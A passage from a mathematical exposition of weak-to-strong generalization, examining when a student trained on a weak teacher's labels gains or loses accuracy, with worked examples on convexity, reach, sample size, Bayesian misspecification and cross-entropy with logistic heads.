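where ρ is the cosine of the angle between t − s, the part of the weak labels that the student does not fit, and f − f*, the part of the truth that the class misses. If ρ is 1, the teacher's labels leave the class in the same direction as the truth, and the gain is at its lowest for that misfit. If ρ is −1, they leave it in the opposite direction, and the gain is at its highest. If ρ is 0, the gain equals the misfit, even if ε is large. The teacher then captures nothing of the part of the truth that the student cannot represent, so the student has nothing to lose by ignoring the rest of the labels.

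Li and Cai construct two targets that fit the same weak labels but give opposite results. Each input consists of three independent signs, u, z and v, which are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The product of any two of them averages zero and each has a mean square of 1, so the mean square of a weighted sum is the sum of its squared weights. The student can use u and z but not v. The teacher answers

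t = 2u + z + v,

so the student learns s = 2u + z and the misfit, the mean square of v, is 1. The target is either ½u + v or its opposite, −½u − v. In both cases the student misses a part of the target with a mean square of 1, so ε is also 1.

| | Target is ½u + v | Target is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's mistake, t − f | 1.5u + z | 2.5u + z + 2v |
| Teacher's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's mistake, s − f | 1.5u + z − v | 2.5u + z + v |
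| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | +3 |

The teacher gives v a weight of +1. If the target does too, the teacher's weight is correct and the student loses accuracy by leaving v out. If the target gives v a weight of −1, the teacher's weight is off by 2, while the student's weight of zero is off by 1. The gains in these two cases are the ends of the interval from M − 2√(Mε) to M + 2√(Mε), so no narrower interval is possible without more information about the target.

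Only the target differs between the two cases. Li and Cai conclude that any procedure that guesses the sign of the gain without clean labels must be wrong at least half the time for one of the two targets, however much unlabeled data it uses. Clean labels can determine the sign because they contain information about the product of v and the target.

In Charikar and colleagues' synthetic experiments, the misfit sometimes matched the student's gain over the teacher and sometimes its loss. With a 2-layer network as the teacher and an 8-layer network as the student, the gain was close to the misfit even though the problem was not exactly realizable. When they swapped the two networks, the misfit instead matched the student's loss of accuracy relative to the teacher. The exact formula predicts this, because when the teacher is nearly perfect, e is close to zero, the misfit is close to ε and the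 gain is close to −ε. They also tried the original roles with both networks pretrained on 5 tasks with 250 examples each, instead of 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each. The larger network now learned the worse features and the misfit again matched a loss, so a student's size does not determine whether its misfit measures a gain or a loss.

Their experiments with real molecules also show that the error terms in Theorem 2 can matter. Under Theorem 1, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit, so this difference cannot be negative. On ESOL, a dataset of how well molecules dissolve in water, the difference averaged −0.89 for one teacher, while the student's actual error was 1.39. Charikar and colleagues took the negative values as a sign that the error terms were not negligible.

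### The straight-line student's gains

The target x² differs from the best line, x − 1/6, by

r(x) = x² − x + 1/6.

This residual has mean square ε = 1/180 and is orthogonal to every line, so it is easy to design teachers whose errors the student copies or filters out.

A teacher that predicts x² + 0.05 has error 0.0025. The constant 0.05 is a line, so the student reproduces it and converges to x − 1/6 + 0.05. The student's error is 0.0025 + 1/180, or about 0.0081. This exceeds the teacher's error by exactly ε = 1/180, the largest possible increase, because the student reproduces all of the teacher's error and also can't fit the curvature of x².

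Now suppose the teacher's mistake is −3r, so its output is −2x² + 3x − 1/2. Its error is 9/180, or 0.05, which is 20 times the first teacher's. No line can reproduce any part of r, so the student converges to x − 1/6, the same line it would learn from clean labels, with an error of 1/180. The gain is 8/180, or about 0.044.

The next table adds several other teachers, with all errors given as multiples of ε.

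| Teacher | Teacher's error | Misfit | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| x² + 0.05 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.45 | −1 |
| x³ | 1.71 | 2.31 | 2.40 | −0.69 |
| x² + r | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| x² + 2r | 4 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| x² − 2r | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| x² − 3r | 9 | 4 | 1 | 8 |

The perfect teacher and x² − 2r both have a misfit of 1, but the gain is −1 with the perfect teacher and 3 with x² − 2r. Conversely, x² + 2r and x² − 2r produce the same gain with misfits of 9 and 1. The teacher x² + r shows that the condition for a guaranteed gain cannot be weaker than M > 4ε, because its misfit is exactly 4ε and its student gains nothing.

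These differences arise from the direction in which each teacher curves. The truth curves upwards, as do the teachers x³ and x² + r, so a student that fits a line to their labels loses curvature that is at least partly correct. The teacher x² − 3r curves downwards, so fitting a line to its labels removes an error.

The absolute harm never exceeds ε, but the harm relative to the teacher's error has no upper limit. If the teacher predicts x² + c, its error is c² and the student's is c² + ε, so the student's error is 1 + ε/c² times the teacher's. That ratio is about 3.2 for c = 0.05, 57 for c = 0.01 and 5,600 for c = 0.001. Improving this teacher makes the student slightly more accurate but increases its error relative to the teacher's. The student's error barely changes between the last two values of c because nearly all of it is approximation error.

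### Convex classes with a boundary

A convex class need not be linear. For example, training might cap a weight or require the student's output to increase with the input. Under such constraints, the student can copy the weak model's error in one direction but not in the opposite one.

Bellec (2015), in *Sharp oracle inequalities for Least Squares estimators in shape restricted regression*, proves an inequality that covers these classes. It uses the tangent cone at f*, which is roughly the set of directions in which one can move from f* without immediately leaving the class. Bellec's result is about noisy data, but it holds for each individual set of errors, so it also applies to a teacher's fixed mistake e. It implies that

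student's error ≤ ε + ‖e_cone‖²,

where e_cone is the projection of e onto the tangent cone. In a linear class, the cone is the class itself and the inequality becomes Li and Cai's equality.

The proof starts from the fact that the angle at s is at least 90 degrees. Expanding that fact around the target gives

‖s − f‖² − ε ≤ 2⟨e, s − f*⟩ − ‖s − f*‖².

Since s − f* lies in the cone, the inner product is at most ‖e_cone‖ times ‖s − f*‖. If a and b are these two lengths, the right side is at most 2ab − b², which never exceeds a² because a² − 2ab + b² = (a − b)² ≥ 0. The projection e_cone is never longer than e, so this is another proof that the harm is at most ε.

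Suppose the straight-line student's slope is capped at 1. The best line, x − 1/6, is still allowed, but it now lies on the boundary of the class. If the teacher adds 0.3(x − 1/2) to the truth, its labels are too steep, and the cap keeps the student at x − 1/6. The student's error is 0.0056, compared with the teacher's 0.0075. If the teacher subtracts 0.3(x − 1/2) instead, its error is the same, but its labels are too shallow, and the cap doesn't stop the student from copying the mistake. The student's error is then 0.0131, which exceeds the teacher's by the full ε. Without the cap, the student would copy the teacher's mistake in both cases and do worse than the teacher by ε each time.

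Fang and Guntuboyina found that misspecification can reduce the transmitted error. Suppose the student's answers cannot be negative, the true answer to some input is −1, and the teacher's answer is −1 plus a small random error. The student answers 0 every time, so the random error does not affect it. If the true answer were 0, the student would copy every positive error. They prove a general version for classes with flat sides, in the limit of small errors that average zero. The student strays no further from f* when the target is outside the class than when the target is f* itself, and often strays less. The student can still be much less accurate than its teacher. In the example, its squared error is 1, while the teacher's is close to zero.

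## What goes wrong when the student's class is not convex?

The earlier example with two functions showed that a student whose class is not convex can be less accurate than its teacher even when the class contains the target. In that case, the student's squared error can approach but not exceed four times the teacher's. Several ordinary design choices break convexity, including using a softmax, limiting how many features the last layer uses, and fixing the total size of that layer's weights.

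### The student's error can be almost four times the teacher's

Suppose the student can learn only the constants 0 and 1, and the target is 0. The teacher outputs 0.6 everywhere, so its squared error is 0.36. Its labels are closer to 1 (a distance of 0.4) than to 0 (a distance of 0.6), so the student learns 1. The student's squared error is 1, almost three times the teacher's.

The student has to round the teacher's answer to 0 or 1, and here it rounds up to 1 although the truth is 0. If the teacher had answered 0.4, the student would have rounded down to 0 and made no error. A student that could learn any constant between 0 and 1 would copy the teacher's answer in both cases.

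For any class that contains the target, the triangle inequality limits the harm. Training picks the member closest to the teacher, and the target is a member, so ‖s − t‖ ≤ ‖f − t‖. Therefore

‖s − f‖ ≤ ‖s − t‖ + ‖t − f‖ ≤ 2‖t − f‖.

Squaring both sides shows that the student's error is at most four times the teacher's. No smaller factor works for every class. If the teacher in the example answers 0.51, its error is 0.2601 and the student's is still 1, which is 3.84 times as large. The ratio approaches 4 as the teacher's answer falls towards 0.5.

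This bound doesn't require perfect training. It holds for any student that fits the weak labels at least as well as the target does.

If the class misses the target, let f* be a member closest to it, at distance √ε. The student is at least as close to the teacher as f* is, and f* is at most √ε + ‖t − f‖ away from the teacher. The same steps then give

‖s − f‖ ≤ √ε + 2‖t − f‖.

Suppose the target is 0.1, so ε is 0.01, and the teacher answers 0.51, for an error of about 0.17. The student still answers 1, so its error is 0.81, just under the bound of 0.85. The harm is 0.64, or 64 times ε, whereas in a convex class it could be at most ε.

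A student trained on accurate weak labels can also end up far from the function it would learn from clean labels. Suppose the student can only learn the constant 0 or the constant 1, the target is 0.49, and the teacher answers 0.51. The student then learns 0 from clean labels and 1 from weak labels. In a convex class, the two learned functions would be at most as far apart as the target and the teacher.

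### Only convex classes are safe with every teacher

Charikar and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers every teacher and every target in the class. A guarantee that broad requires convexity, at least for closed classes in a finite-dimensional space, such as the space of functions on a finite list of inputs. (A closed class contains its own boundary, so in finite dimensions every teacher has a closest member in the class.) Every closed non-convex class in such a space contains a target for which some teacher is better than even a perfectly trained student.

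To prove this, assume that a closed class F has no such pair. Take any function t outside F as the teacher, and let s be the closest member of F. By assumption, the student is never worse than the teacher, whichever member of F is the target:

‖s − f‖ ≤ ‖t − f‖ for every f in F.

The functions at least as close to s as to t form a half-space, bounded by the plane that bisects the segment from s to t at a right angle. All of F therefore lies in this half-space, but t does not, because t is closer to itself than to s.

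Every function outside F gives a half-space like this one. All these half-spaces contain F, and every function outside F lies outside at least one of them, so their intersection is exactly F. Half-spaces are convex, and any intersection of convex sets is convex, so a closed class without a harmful pair must be convex.

Every harmful teacher has a whole region of harmful teachers near it. If a teacher t with student s is harmful, moving t very slightly towards s makes s the only closest member of the class. All teachers near the moved one then have students near s, so they are harmful too. The proof does not show how large this region is or whether real teachers fall into it. They may not, since the gain still tracked the misfit when Charikar and colleagues put non-linear activations after the last layer.

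### A tiny change in the labels can switch the outcome

Bunt and Motzkin independently proved in the mid-1930s that a closed set in a finite-dimensional space is convex if every point of the space has exactly one nearest point in the set, a result that *Chebyshev Sets, Klee Sets, and Chebyshev Centers with respect to Bregman Distances* (2010) calls classical. Every closed non-convex class in such a space therefore has at least one teacher with more than one closest student. For that teacher, the pseudo-true target is not unique, and even unlimited labels do not determine which function the student learns.

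*Bregman distances and Chebyshev sets* (Bauschke, Wang and colleagues, 2007) extends the theorem to Bregman distances, a family that includes squared distance and KL divergence. Functions on infinitely many inputs can form an infinite-dimensional space, where the question is harder. In 1961, Victor Klee asked whether the theorem holds in every Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of Euclidean space. *Applications of Convex Analysis within Mathematics* (2013) proves that it does for weakly closed sets, which satisfy a stricter condition than closed sets.

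To see what happens near a tie, suppose each input consists of two independent random signs, u and z, as in Li and Cai's example. The student may use only one of these two features, so it can learn any multiple of u or any multiple of z, but no mixture. The target is u. If the teacher answers 0.8u + 0.8z, the functions 0.8u and 0.8z fit its labels equally well. Raising either weight by 0.01 breaks the tie:

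| Teacher | Student | Misfit | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81u + 0.80z | 0.81u | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.80u + 0.81z | 0.81z | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.66 | −0.96 |

The mean squared difference between the two teachers is only 0.0002, and their students have the same misfit. But one student uses the right feature and has a much lower error than its teacher, while the other uses the wrong feature and has more than twice its teacher's error.

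The same switch can happen in any class where some teacher t has two closest students. Moving t towards either one, by any amount, makes that one the only closest student. An arbitrarily small change in the labels can therefore replace one student with the other, however far apart the two students are.

### How much curvature can the guarantee tolerate?

Slight curvature can be enough to make a class non-convex. *Curvature Measures* (Federer, 1959) introduced the reach, which describes how far such a class is from being convex. The reach of a closed class is the largest distance r such that every function closer than r to the class has only one closest member.

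A closed convex class has infinite reach. The class that contains only the constants 0 and 1 has a reach of 0.5, because the nearest tie is the constant 0.5. The class that allows only one feature has a reach of zero, because its two lines cross at the origin and there are ties arbitrarily close to the crossing, such as 0.001u + 0.001z.

If the misfit M is small enough that √M < r, a weaker version of Theorem 1 holds for every target in the class. Start at the student s and move in a straight line through the teacher t. Federer's results imply that s remains the closest member at every distance below r. Let c be the point at distance r:

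c = s + (r/√M)(t − s).

No member of the class is closer to c than r, so ‖f − c‖² ≥ r² for the target f. Expanding the left side gives

‖f − s‖² − 2(r/√M)⟨f − s, t − s⟩ + r² ≥ r²,

which simplifies to

2⟨f − s, t − s⟩ ≤ (√M/r)‖f − s‖².

In a convex class, the inner product is at most zero, which means that the angle at s is at least 90 degrees. Here the angle can be smaller, but the reach limits by how much. The teacher's error is

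‖t − f‖² = ‖s − f‖² + M − 2⟨f − s, t − s⟩ ≥ (1 − √M/r)‖s − f‖² + M.

Rearranging this gives

student's error ≤ (teacher's error − M)/(1 − √M/r).

As r grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the bound turns into Theorem 1.

The unit circle shows how this works. Suppose the student can use both features, u and z, but the squares of its two weights must add up to 1. Its class is then a circle of radius 1. The reach is also 1, because the center is the only point with more than one closest point on the circle. Let the student be u and the target ½u + 0.866z, which is 60 degrees further around the circle. The student's error is 1. Two different teachers, one 0.2 inside the circle and one 0.2 outside, lead to this student:

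| Teacher | Teacher's error | Misfit | Student's error | Gain | Bound on the student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8u (inside) | 0.84 | 0.04 | 1 | −0.16 | 0.80/0.8 = 1 |
| 1.2u (outside) | 1.24 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.24 | 1.20/0.8 = 1.5 |

The bound is exact for the inside teacher but loose for the outside one, because it allows for the class curving in the worse direction. Theorem 1 still holds in full for the outside teacher, because the closest point to 1.2u in the whole disc, which is convex, is also u. The student is therefore the same as if its class were the disc, and the theorem limits its error to 1.24 − 0.04 = 1.20.

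The convex hull of a class is the set of all weighted averages of its members. For any class, if the hull's closest function to the teacher already belongs to the class, training on the class gives the same student as training on the hull. The student then cannot be worse than its teacher for any target in the class.

When the teacher is on the wrong side, the target's distance matters. Rearranging the reach bound gives

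gain ≥ M − (√M/r) × student's error.

The student is therefore at least as good as its teacher if its error is at most r√M. For the teacher 0.8u, this limit is 0.2, which corresponds to targets within about 26 degrees of the student. The circle is almost straight over such a short arc, but at 60 degrees it has curved enough that the teacher, which lies inside the circle, is closer to the target than the student is.

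Completing the square in √M turns the same inequality into a limit on the harm:

harm ≤ (student's error)²/(4r²).

Since the student's error is at most four times the teacher's, the harm is also at most 4(teacher's error)²/r². With a reach of 1 and a teacher's error of 0.01, the harm is at most 0.0004, or 4 percent of the teacher's error. It becomes negligible relative to the teacher's error as the teacher improves, unlike the harm under a misspecified target. (The condition √M < r holds automatically here once the teacher's error is below r², because the misfit can't exceed the teacher's error when the class contains the target.)

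A positive reach also prevents the student from switching suddenly. *On the structure of sets with positive reach* (2016) uses Federer's result that projection onto such a set is Lipschitz near the set, so a small change in the labels causes at most a proportionally small change in the student. If two teachers are both within distance m of the class, and m is less than the reach r, their students are at most 1/(1 − m/r) times as far apart as the teachers are. At a distance of 0.2 from the unit circle, this factor is 1.25.

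Neither protection applies to a class with a reach of zero. In the one-feature example, dividing the target and the second teacher by 100 brings the teacher's error below 0.0001, but the student's error is still 2.4 times the teacher's. Applying the bound to a real student requires a lower limit on the reach of its class, which neither the weak labels nor the training loss provides.

### With finite samples, the best student is harder to find

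Non-convexity also affects how many weak labels the student needs. Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1998), in *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss*, studied agnostic learning, in which the labels can come from anything and the learner must find a member of its class that fits them almost as well as possible. Suppose the learner's error on the labels should be within α of the best achievable, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Lee and colleagues compared the number of labels needed:

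- A non-convex class needs at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/α² labels.
- A convex class needs at most on the order of (1/α)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/δ)), provided that its pseudodimension, a measure of complexity, is finite.

For α = 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms, these are 10,000 labels and 100 labels.

Mendelson and Williamson (2002), in *Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes*, found a gap in the proof of the lower bound. Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (2008), in *Correction to “The Importance of Convexity in Learning With Squared Loss”*, confirmed the bound for finite-dimensional classes and many others, including any class that, with its boundary added, is still non-convex when restricted to some finite set of inputs.

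The original argument used noisy labels, but a teacher's answers are often a fixed function of the input. Mendelson (2008), in *Lower Bounds for the Empirical Minimization Algorithm*, proved that the slow rate can occur without noise. The proof starts from a function that has two closest members in the student's class and moves it towards one of them by about 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. That member is now the best, but its advantage is only about as large as the random variation in the sample. The other member therefore fits the sample better with a probability that does not shrink as n grows.

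Suppose the student's class contains only the constants 0 and 1, and a teacher answers 1 for 45 percent of inputs and 0 for the rest. The constant 0 is the better fit, with a misfit of 0.45 compared with 0.55 for the constant 1. The student picks whichever answer appears more often in its sample. With 100 labels, it wrongly picks 1 about 16 percent of the time if it breaks ties at random. With 10,000 labels, it would almost never make this mistake with the same teacher, but it would still be wrong about 16 percent of the time with a teacher that answers 1 for 49.5 percent of inputs. The mistake adds 0.10 to the misfit in the example with 100 labels and 0.01 in the one with 10,000, so a hundred times as many labels reduce the extra misfit in the worst cases only by a factor of ten.

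If the student could learn any constant between 0 and 1, it would learn the average label. That average would typically be off by about 0.05 with 100 labels and 0.005 with 10,000. The extra misfit is the square of this error, so it would fall a hundredfold, from about 0.0025 to 0.000025.

Slow learning is a problem only near ties. Mendelson (2008), in *Obtaining fast error rates in nonconvex situations*, proved that the error falls quickly for every reasonable fixed target, even if the class is not convex. The student's fixed target is the teacher, which supplies the labels. The guarantee weakens as the teacher approaches a tie, because it includes a constant proportional to λ/(λ − 1). If the teacher, moving directly away from the student, would reach a tie at distance r from the student, then λ = r/√M, where √M is the teacher's current distance. The constant is therefore proportional to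 1/(1 − √M/r), the same factor as in the reach bound. For the teacher 0.8u inside the circle, the tie is at the center, so λ is 5 and the factor is 1.25.

These rates describe how well the student fits its teacher, and they can greatly understate the effect on its true error. Suppose the target in the example with two constants is 0. A student that wrongly picks 1 has a true error of 1 instead of 0. With 10,000 labels and the 49.5 percent teacher, its extra misfit is 0.01, so a developer who compared it on weak labels with a student that picks 0 would see almost no difference. In a convex class, a student with an extra misfit of 0.01 would be within a squared distance of 0.01 of the best fit.

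Sampling variation can also help. If the teacher answers 1 for 50.5 percent of inputs, a student with unlimited labels picks 1, which is worse than the teacher. With 10,000 labels, the student still has about a 16 percent chance of picking 0, which is correct. That chance shrinks toward zero as the number of labels grows.

One way to avoid ties is to train on the convex hull. *The Importance of Convexity in Learning with Squared Loss* shows that if the original class has finite pseudodimension, on the order of 1/α² labels, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to learn the closure of the hull, which is about as many as the non-convex class needs. The closure contains every target in the original class, so Theorem 1 applies to it. Mulgund and Pabbaraju approximate a hull by averaging several last layers.

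Using the convex hull protects against the worst outcomes, but the student can then copy mistakes that the smaller class would have corrected, such as an answer of 0.4 when the truth is 0.

Star aggregation searches only part of the convex hull. It first finds the member of the class that fits the labels best, then searches the line segments that connect this member to the others. *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation* (2021) derives fast learning rates for methods of this kind, which can return functions outside the original class.

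### Bayesian averages can leave the class

A Bayesian learner predicts with an average of the members of its class, weighted by how well they explain the data. If the class isn't convex, that average can lie outside it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a counterpart of Berk's result for infinite-dimensional models, showing when the posterior concentrates near the members with the smallest KL divergence from the data. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out that such theorems need much stronger conditions than their counterparts for correct models. They give a simple regression problem in which the posterior fails to concentrate near those members at practical sample sizes.

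Grünwald and van Ommen generate half of the data with inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and labels drawn from a normal distribution centered on 0. In the other half, the input and the label are both exactly 0. The learner considers polynomials up to degree 50 and assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere. The class contains the best function, the constant 0, so only the assumption about the noise is wrong. Yet after 100 examples, the average prediction is a wiggly curve that is far from 0 at most inputs. In a related experiment in the longer version of the paper (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014), the squared error was about three times the best achievable until about 100 examples.

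Although the exact points lie on the correct curve, they help an average of polynomials get a good score for its probabilities even when the individual polynomials predict badly. Many high-degree polynomials pass close to 0 at the input 0 and disagree elsewhere. Their average can therefore have a very narrow distribution at 0 and a wider one at other inputs, which matches the uneven noise better than any single polynomial can. Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when the average explains the observed data better than the best single member of the class does.

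They call misspecification benign if no mixture of the model's members is closer to the true distribution than the best single member, and bad if some mixture is closer. The same convex-hull condition separates the two teachers in the circle example, where misspecification is benign with the outside teacher and bad with the inside one. A convex model can only have benign misspecification.

The polynomials form a convex class, since the average of two polynomials is another polynomial. The probability distributions the learner assigns to labels do not form a convex set, because averaging two bell curves with different centers can give a curve with two peaks. So a least-squares student with frozen features satisfies the convexity condition in Theorem 1, but a Bayesian version of the same student, with normal noise, does not satisfy the corresponding condition for distributions.

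A smaller example in the 2014 version shows that misspecification slows learning even when the class has only two members. The learner believes that a coin lands heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time. The true rate is 60 percent, so 80 percent is the better choice. After 50 tosses, the data still fail to favor 80 percent in about 10 percent of cases, which would almost never happen if it were the true rate. With more tosses, the learner settles on 80 percent.

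Recovery is less certain in the regression problem. Grünwald and van Ommen stress that their experiments, which use finite samples and finitely many models, only suggest that the learner would fail forever with infinitely many models. Grünwald and Langford had proved permanent failure for a related but more artificial classification problem. With a single large but finite model, the learner eventually finds the best function, but it needs far more data than it would if the model were correct.

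As a remedy, Grünwald and van Ommen raise the likelihood to a power below 1, called the learning rate, so that the data change the weights more slowly. Their SafeBayes algorithm chooses this power by testing how well individual members drawn from the posterior predict the next example. Testing their average would not work, because it can score well even when the members are bad. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4, and its predictions were much better. They also cite work by De Heide in which SafeBayes substantially outperformed standard Bayesian inference on several real datasets.

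A teacher that is very consistent on easy inputs and erratic on hard ones could produce the same kind of uneven noise. SafeBayes would then help the student find its best approximation to the teacher, but that approximation can still be less accurate than the teacher.

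## What changes with cross-entropy and classification?

Classifiers output probabilities and are usually trained with cross-entropy instead of squared error. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, so it matters whether the student or the teacher comes first in the formula. The gain theorem carries over if the student's model class is convex in probabilities and training puts the student first, which reverses the usual order. A standard classifier trained in the usual order can have a higher cross-entropy than its teacher even when the target is in the student's model class. The student's accuracy can also fall to 50 percent even though the answer the teacher gives the highest probability is always right.

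Most of what follows uses yes-or-no questions, so f is now the true probability of "yes", and t and s are the probabilities given by the teacher and the student. KL(t‖s) is the KL divergence averaged over inputs. The cross-entropy of a model against the truth is KL(f‖model) plus the entropy of f, which is the same for every model. The student's gain over the teacher in cross-entropy is therefore KL(f‖t) − KL(f‖s).

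### The gain theorem for Bregman divergences

Squared error and KL divergence are both Bregman divergences, each of which comes from a strictly convex function ψ:

D(p, q) = ψ(p) − ψ(q) − ψ′(q)(p − q).

This is the gap at p between ψ and its tangent line at q. If ψ(p) = p², the gap is (p − q)². If ψ(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), the gap is KL(p‖q), and ψ′(p) is the logit, log(p/(1 − p)).

Bregman divergences obey a version of the law of cosines. For KL divergence it reads

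KL(f‖t) = KL(f‖s) + KL(s‖t) + ⟨f − s, logit s − logit t⟩.

The last term plays the part of the cross term in Charikar and colleagues' proof, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju use the same geometry to find its sign. Suppose the student minimizes KL(s‖t). If s moves a small step towards f, the loss changes at a rate of exactly ⟨f − s, logit s − logit t⟩. That rate can't be negative if the class is convex and contains f, because s is already the minimum. Therefore

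KL(f‖s) ≤ KL(f‖t) − KL(s‖t).

The student's cross-entropy is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit, which is now KL(s‖t). The theorem requires the target to be in the class, the class to be convex as a set of probability functions, and all probabilities to lie strictly between 0 and 1. For other Bregman divergences, Mulgund and Pabbaraju also require that two functions converge to each other whenever the divergence between them shrinks to zero. KL divergence always satisfies this technical condition. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) independently proves the same inequality for KL divergence.

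### Why the student comes first

Ordinary cross-entropy training minimizes KL(t‖s), with the teacher's labels t first. Mulgund and Pabbaraju instead minimize KL(s‖t), often called the reverse KL divergence. Their proof requires this order because the truth f comes first in the error KL(f‖s). The step from the student s towards f produces the right cross term only if s and f occupy the same position, with t fixed in the other.

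The earlier student that gives one probability for all inputs, with a teacher that says 0.9 for half of them and 0.6 for the rest, shows the difference. Ordinary training gives 0.75, as before, but reverse training averages the logits and gives 0.786. If the true probability is the same for every input, the gains in cross-entropy are:

| True probability | Gain with ordinary training | Gain with reverse training |
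|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.102 | 0.067 |
| 0.75 | 0.071 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

With reverse training, the misfit is 0.067, and the gain equals it in every row. With ordinary training, the misfit is 0.063, and the gain can be larger or smaller than that. Reverse training therefore makes the gain predictable from the misfit, but it does not always produce the better student.

Ordinary training is still safe if the class really is convex in probabilities and contains the target. At the minimum of KL(t‖s), a small step towards f cannot improve the fit, which means that

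the average of tf/s + (1 − t)(1 − f)/(1 − s) is at most 1.

The student's error minus the teacher's, KL(f‖s) − KL(f‖t), is the average of f log(t/s) + (1 − f) log((1 − t)/(1 − s)). Since the logarithm is concave, this difference is at most the logarithm of the average above, which is at most zero. The student therefore cannot have a higher cross-entropy than its teacher, but it may improve on the teacher by less than the misfit.

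### What an ordinary logistic head guarantees

The function class of a real classifier is rarely convex in probabilities. A logistic head computes a weighted sum of frozen features and treats it as a logit, which the sigmoid function σ turns into a probability. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that the class of such heads is convex in logits but not in probabilities.

Yao and colleagues motivate their convexity assumption with the example of training the last linear layer, but that layer's outputs stop being a convex class once they become probabilities. The earlier feature, which equals 1 at input A and 2 at input B, shows why. A weight of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 at both inputs, and a weight of 2 gives 0.88 at A and 0.98 at B. Averaging these predictions gives 0.69 at A and 0.74 at B, with logits of 0.80 and 1.05. No single weight can produce this pair, because any weight makes the logit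 at B twice the logit at A.

Ordinary cross-entropy suits the geometry of logits. One of the Bregman divergences that Mulgund and Pabbaraju list takes logits as inputs and equals the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. Ordinary training therefore already makes the student the first argument of this logit divergence.

The consequence is an exact formula for the gain, though not in the cross-entropy against the truth. At the minimum of KL(t‖s), the derivative with respect to every weight is zero, which means that (t − s) times each feature averages zero. (This assumes no regularization and teacher probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so that the best weights are finite.) Every logit function in the class is a weighted sum of the features, so t − s is orthogonal to all of them. The law of cosines, with the letters rearranged, gives

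KL(t‖f) = KL(t‖s) + KL(s‖f) + ⟨t − s, logit s − logit f⟩.

If the target is in the class, logit s − logit f is a weighted sum of the features too, so the last term is zero:

KL(t‖f) = KL(t‖s) + KL(s‖f).

When the error measure takes the model as its first argument and the truth as its second, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by exactly the misfit. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang et al., 2025) proves an inequality of this form for a related regression problem, but it assumes convexity in the outputs and needs an extra condition on the models' confidence. A logistic head doesn't need the confidence condition because its class is linear in logits.

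The order of the arguments in the KL divergence changes what counts as a large error. KL(f‖s) is large when the student gives a low probability to an answer that is often true, and KL(s‖f) is large when it gives a high probability to an answer that is rarely true. If every question has a definite answer, f is always 0 or 1. KL(s‖f) is then infinite for any student that is not completely certain, and no finite weights can represent f, so the formula does not apply.

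Even when it does apply, the student can be worse in the usual sense. Suppose the truth is 0.5 at both A and B, which the student can represent with a weight of 0. The teacher predicts 0.95 at both. The weight that best fits the teacher is about 2.03, so the student predicts 0.88 at A and 0.98 at B.

| Measure of error | Teacher | Student | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(model‖f) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
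| KL(f‖model) | 0.83 | 0.90 | −0.07 |

The student is less overconfident than the teacher at A but more overconfident at B, because the same weight counts twice at B. KL(f‖model) penalizes extreme confidence heavily, so the added error at B outweighs the improvement at A. The target is in the class and training is exact, so the student does worse than the teacher only because the class is not convex in probabilities.

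### Averaging several heads

Mulgund and Pabbaraju's remedy is to attach k logistic heads to the same features and average their probabilities. Training adjusts all the heads and their shares in the average to minimize KL(s‖t). With enough heads, these averages cover the whole convex hull of the original class. For N different inputs, N + 1 heads always suffice, but that is far too many in practice. They prove that with k heads and two answers,

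KL(f‖s) ≤ KL(f‖t) − KL(s‖t) + O(1/√k).

For c possible answers, the error term is O(√(c/k)).

Any function in the hull is a weighted average of heads, so the proof treats the weights as probabilities, draws k heads at random and averages them equally. The expected misfit of this average exceeds that of the original function by at most on the order of c/k, and at least one set of k heads must have a misfit no larger than the expected one. The proof then uses Pinsker's inequality to translate this small excess misfit into an effect on the true error. The square root comes from this step, because the inequality bounds the difference between two sets of probabilities by the square root of their KL divergence.

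Making the error term ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many heads. Without its constant, the error term with 100 heads is 0.14 for two answers and 3.2 for a thousand. The constant grows as the heads' probabilities approach 0, so the theorem requires the average inverse of those probabilities to be finite. A penalty on large weights can ensure this.

In the example with inputs A and B, an average of two heads can reproduce the teacher's 0.95 at both inputs. The student then copies the teacher, which removes the harm but also any gain. Averaging also has a computational drawback, because reverse KL is not a convex function of the heads' weights and training may not find the minimum.

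The theorem still assumes the target is in the original class. In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's experiments on real data, where this assumption did not hold, the gain was smaller than the misfit.

### When the target lies outside the class

For a single logistic head with ordinary training, the last term in the law of cosines no longer vanishes. Let h be the logit of any function in the class. Since t − s is orthogonal to both logit s and h,

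KL(t‖f) − KL(s‖f) = KL(t‖s) − ⟨t − s, logit f − h⟩.

The extra term works like the one for squared error, except that it involves the part of the true logits that the model class cannot represent.

Consider again the student that can give only one probability, but let the truth itself be 0.9 for half of the inputs and 0.6 for the rest, and let the teacher be perfect. Ordinary training gives 0.75, as before. The misfit is 0.063 and the extra term is 0.134, so the gain in this measure is −0.071. In cross-entropy against the truth, the gain is −0.063, which is minus the approximation error. (Here ε is the smallest value of KL(f‖g) for any g in the class.)

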